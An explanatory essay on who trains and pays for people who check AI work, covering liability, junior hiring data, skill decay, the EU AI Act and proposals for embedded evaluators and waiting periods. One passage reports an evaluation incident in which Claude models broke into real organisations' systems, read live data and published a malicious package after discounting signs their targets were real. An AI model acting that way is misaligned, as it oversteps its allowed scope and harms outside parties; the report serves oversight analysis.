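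Responsibility has a different kind of cost, which is the expected harm from errors. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent and $10,000 of harm for each error, an opinion that costs $1 to produce carries $10 of expected harm. Better checking lowers that figure, and, as with the liability part of a radiologist's signature, higher wages don't raise it. But the company would have to reduce errors to one in 10,000 before expected harm fell to the $1 cost of production. Until then, most of what the customer buys is someone's agreement to pay for mistakes. Where the law requires a named person to answer for the work, that person also needs enough time to understand what they are signing, and software can shorten that time only as far as the law and the signer's own caution allow.

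## Who trains and pays for human checkers

When a person has to answer for an AI system's work, someone must train that person, and someone must pay for their time. Markets may underfund both. People learn to judge work mainly by doing it, and AI now does much of the work that beginners used to learn on. A company that skips a check keeps all of the saving, while other people may suffer much of the harm.

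### Why firms stop training beginners

Suppose an accountancy firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year. The trainee does routine work worth $50,000 and takes up $10,000 of a senior accountant's time, so a year of training costs the firm $20,000. If AI can do the same work for $1,000, the trainee's work is worth only $1,000 to the firm, and a year of training costs $69,000.

A firm recovers what it spends on training only if the trainee later stays for less than a rival would pay. A rival that trains nobody can afford to offer more, so each firm would rather hire a qualified accountant than train one. Trainees could pay for their own training through fees or lower wages, as many medical students do. But few people would spend ten years and their savings learning a skill that AI might acquire within three years.

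Catalini and colleagues call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model,

growth of experience = δ × education^γ × (work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × experience

δ is the speed of learning, and d is the rate at which experience fades. Two parameters range from 0 to 1: γ is the importance of education relative to practice, and σ is how closely simulated practice resembles real work. Education and practice are multiplied together, so people who never practise gain no experience however long they study.

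If γ is 0.5 and AI takes over three-quarters of a trainee's work, the trainee learns half as fast as before. If the trainee spends the freed time on simulated cases that are half as useful as real ones, learning recovers to 79 per cent of its old speed. Simulation could therefore replace much of the lost practice, but firms that used to earn money from trainees' work would have to pay for the simulations.

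Experienced checkers also help make themselves replaceable, because AI systems can learn from each correction they make. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". This learning could reduce the future shortage of checkers if AI comes to check as well as they do. Otherwise, companies may stop training people before they have a substitute.

### When a shortage would appear

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates execution, which means producing a first version of something, from evaluation, which means judging whether it is correct. Cheap execution affects evaluation at two different times. The immediate effect is that people have more to check:

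share of work checked = m + (1 − m) × checkers' capacity / capacity needed

m is the share that machines can check, and the total can't exceed 100 per cent. If machines can check 20 per cent and people have half the capacity they need for the rest, 60 per cent of the work gets a check. If AI then doubles the amount of work, the share falls to 40 per cent.

When firms take on fewer beginners, the number of experienced checkers doesn't fall until much later. Suppose a profession has 100,000 experienced checkers, training takes ten years, and 3.3 per cent leave each year, the rate Gan uses as an illustration. If firms cut their intake of beginners by 19 per cent today, the number of experienced checkers stays the same for ten years. After twenty years it is about 94,600, and eventually it settles at 81,000. Pay for checkers would therefore be a poor early warning of a shortage, since it might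 not rise until a decade after firms had stopped training enough people.

Both kinds of capacity are under pressure at AI research conferences. At ICLR, one of the largest, Gan found that each paper still received about four reviews as submissions grew, but after 2022 reviews became shorter and reviewers less confident. Submissions rose by about 60 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and the conference more than doubled its list of reviewers, partly through a new rule requiring many authors to review. The number of area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh up the reviews, rose by only 32 per cent, so each handled about 14 submissions instead of 12. Organisers can recruit more reviewers within a year, but people who can settle disagreements between reviewers are harder to find.

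Gan's broader tests give the theory little support so far. White-collar occupations that involve more execution have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no sudden change after 2022. A test for larger losses among younger workers found none. The prediction about experienced checkers remains untested, and it may be too early to test because most people who would have started training in 2023 would still be juniors.

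### Better software, weaker reserves

The skill of existing checkers could decline much sooner than their number. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that uses both software and people to find errors. The people lose skill unless they practise or train, which costs money. The software sometimes becomes unavailable, leaving people to find errors with little help from it.

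Better software catches more of the errors that skilled people would have caught. An extra hour of practice prevents less harm while the software works, so the organisation pays for less practice. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that bear all the harm from their mistakes and differ only in software quality.

| Quality of the software | Routine work kept for practice | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
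|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Better software still reduces missed errors overall. Over a long period that includes software failures, the organisation with the best software misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the worst misses 15 per cent. The loss of human skill becomes dangerous when a single error during a failure could be catastrophic, or when whatever disables the software also causes more errors. A new kind of case that the software can't read could both disable it and cause more errors.

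Training people only after the software has failed takes too long. If skill fades by 10 per cent a period and new training takes four periods to help, the organisation needs about 37 per cent more skill than its minimum when the failure begins. It could also delay decisions or accept more false alarms. In the simulation, letting people wrongly flag 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent raises the share of errors they find at the start of a failure from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent.

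The closest real evidence comes from colonoscopy. Gan and Gan cite a study of several clinics that measured how often doctors found precancerous growths when working without AI. The rate was 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study didn't assign clinics at random, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall. Mitchell and colleagues collect other evidence that long use of AI weakens the judgement overseers need. They propose that employers rotate overseers and train them to notice their own fatigue.

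### Are fewer juniors getting in?

American payroll data analysed by Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that by June 2026 the fall in hiring had left employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. The fall appears where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them, while employment has stayed level or grown where they use it mostly as an aid.

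France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since the end of 2022, although fewer contracts are ending too. Beginners also compete with more experienced applicants for the remaining jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes figures from the jobs site Indeed showing that American adverts for entry-level jobs fell 7.5 per cent in the year to May 2026, and that people with at least ten years' experience made 30 per cent of the applications.

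Remote work is the strongest rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because beginners who rarely meet colleagues are harder to train. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used records of 243 million hires and 407 million job adverts to test both explanations. When they tested each separately, a large increase in exposure to either remote work or AI predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they tested the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

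The timing also supports remote work as an explanation. According to the newsletter *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the junior share of hires in four countries was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT launched. But the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remained after they adjusted for remote work, and it kept widening into 2026. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home, with a correlation of 0.77, so small differences in method can change which of the two appears responsible.

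Young workers also do badly in ordinary downturns. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that young people's employment in exposed industries recently fell about 16 per cent relative to other groups, compared with 15 and 18 per cent after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Older workers' employment in the same industries also fell in those recessions, but this time it seems to have risen slightly, which looks less like a general slump.

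Other measures show no special problem for juniors. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that adverts for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell at similar rates, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

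Unemployment can be low even when too few people are learning to check AI's work. A graduate who wanted to be an auditor and now manages a café has a job, but won't become an experienced auditor. Employment figures also count juniors who keep their jobs but let AI do the work they would have learned from.

The fall in junior hiring therefore looks real, but how much AI contributed to it is uncertain. If remote work is responsible, employers could organise office days around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests. If AI is responsible, more time in the office would help trainees learn but wouldn't make their routine work worth paying for again.

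### Who pays when nobody checks

Even a firm with plenty of trained checkers may choose not to use them. In the tax example, each opinion cost $1 to produce and the error rate was 2 per cent. A $50 review cut the expected harm per opinion from $200 to $100. The firm's own cost per opinion depends on how much of that harm it has to pay for.

| Share of the harm the firm pays for | Cost without a review | Cost with a review |
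|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 | $51 |
| 30% | $61 | $81 |
| 50% | $101 | $101 |
| 100% | $201 | $151 |

A firm that gets less than 50 per cent of the benefit of a review saves money by skipping it, even if the review would be worth twice its cost to society. Competition makes this worse if customers can't tell which opinions a person has reviewed, because a firm that skips reviews can charge less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the chief executive of Anthropic warns of a similar race to the bottom among AI companies.

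Partial responsibility also discourages training. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation using the middle-quality software keeps less than a quarter as much skill when it bears 30 per cent of the harm as when it bears all of it. When the software fails, the organisation's people find 23 per cent of errors, compared with 50 per cent under full responsibility.

Anthropic's own tests have harmed outsiders. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. A misconfiguration left the machines connected to the internet, and the models entered the real systems of three organisations. One model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

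Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped expose the problem sooner. Anthropic and its testing partner would have paid for those checks, but the outside organisations suffered the break-ins. The two that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic bore some of the cost, since it stopped its cybersecurity tests, reviewed 141,006 test runs and helped with repairs. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and said it had notified everyone affected. It also revised its view that the July incidents were mainly operational failures, because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real.

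### Liability and insurance

Liability for harm moves a firm down the table, closer to the row where a review pays for itself. The firm can still choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, which might be a better AI reviewer. Honest firms mainly pay for lawyers, insurance and the compensation they would owe anyway.

Liability works only if victims know who harmed them. An organisation that never discovers a break-in can't claim for it. If victims trace two errors in five, a firm that settles every claim in full still pays for only 40 per cent of the harm, and with the table's figures it would skip the review. A small firm can also go bankrupt before paying for a large disaster.

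Insurance helps when a bankrupt firm can't pay, because the insurer can, and insurers can charge less to firms that check carefully. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to compete by guaranteeing what their AI produces, a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service". But insurers already exclude AI from some medical policies because they fear many claims at once, and they may decline the cases where insurance would matter most.

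Full liability wouldn't necessarily preserve human skill either. The organisations in Gan and Gan's table already paid for all the harm they caused, and the one with the best software still kept up no human practice. Requiring it to keep enough human skill to find half of all errors during any failure would raise its costs by about 15 per cent.

Competition between firms is less of an obstacle to liability than to voluntary checking, because every firm selling in a country faces the same courts. Competition between countries is harder to deal with, because a government that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to limit the damages they can owe, especially if many of the victims live abroad.

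### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

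The cost depends on how companies interpret the rules, because Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every decision. A bank could assign one trained employee to watch a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to test whether they could manage without it.

Other industries maintain skills by requiring a minimum amount of practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status. Seven 8-hour shifts come to about 11 per cent of a full-time job. If tax reviewers spent that much time working without AI, and the practice produced nothing useful, a $50 review would cost about $56. The extra $6 is small compared with the cost of losing the skill, although nobody knows whether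 11 per cent would be enough for tax reviewers.

The Act covers foreign companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU, so its rules don't put European sellers at a disadvantage there. Competition between states still affects when the rules apply, since the EU delayed them as part of a wider effort to lighten regulation of business. A company that trained overseers for the original date paid for a year or more of preparation that its rivals could postpone.

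### Public money for evaluators

Governments could pay for the training that firms avoid. Catalini and colleagues argue that governments should treat the means of checking AI, including reliable records of the right answers, as public goods. A library of audit cases with known errors costs the same to build whether one firm or a thousand use it to train people. No single firm has much reason to pay for it, and a firm that did would want to keep it from its rivals.

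Public money could also employ evaluators who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Suppose a government hires 1,000 of them at a total employment cost of $300,000 each, or $300 million a year. They couldn't test much without AI, so the government would also have to budget for computing. If each evaluator used as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher, or $600,000 over 250 working days at list prices, the total would be $900 million a year, two-thirds of it for computing.

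Public employment would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they judge. A policy framework Anthropic published in 2026 would instead require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder. To stop companies choosing the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. Developers would still pay, but evaluators would no longer lose clients for writing unfavourable reports.

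One country can fund evaluators without slowing its own companies, so rivalry between states is less of a barrier to funding them than to imposing a waiting period. But other countries would benefit from the results too, so each government has a reason to let another pay. AI companies can also hire away the best evaluators, just as accountancy firms can poach each other's trainees.

### Evaluators inside the labs and a waiting period

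Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. The speed limits would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

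Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators, who can see problems that a company might not report and who cost little compared with the computing they oversee. But a company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient, which is a good reason to require access by law.

The waiting period would not give people enough time to read everything. In 90 days, which include about 64 working days, fifty evaluators working eight hours a day could work 25,600 hours. When Anthropic searched its records for further break-ins, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed them. People would have needed about 153,000 hours to read them at one minute each. A wait is therefore most useful for investigating what AI reviewers flag and fixing any problems found. The company could also use some of the idle computing power to test safeguards, as OpenAI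 did during its pause.

Competition matters more for this remedy than for the others. If a company's closest rival is three months behind, waiting 90 days uses up its whole lead. A law that binds every American company removes that problem among them but leaves foreign companies free to continue. If a new generation of models takes six months and the wait adds three, a company that waits builds two generations in 18 months instead of three. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on exports of AI technology. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

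Critics object that a leading company shouldn't write the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure is dangerous but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Amodei acknowledges a tension in his strategy, because a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

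The parts of the proposal would affect competition differently. Risk reports and audits cost roughly the same whatever a company's size. If they cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 per cent for one with $50 million. A waiting period hurts the leader most if followers may keep going, but it helps preserve the leader's position if everyone has to wait.

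Congress could exempt companies whose models are well behind the most capable ones, which would protect most small firms from the fixed costs. The exemption would have to depend on the model's capabilities rather than the company's size, because a small company with a dangerous model can harm outsiders as badly as a large one and has less money to compensate them. A public body would then need its own evaluators to measure those capabilities.
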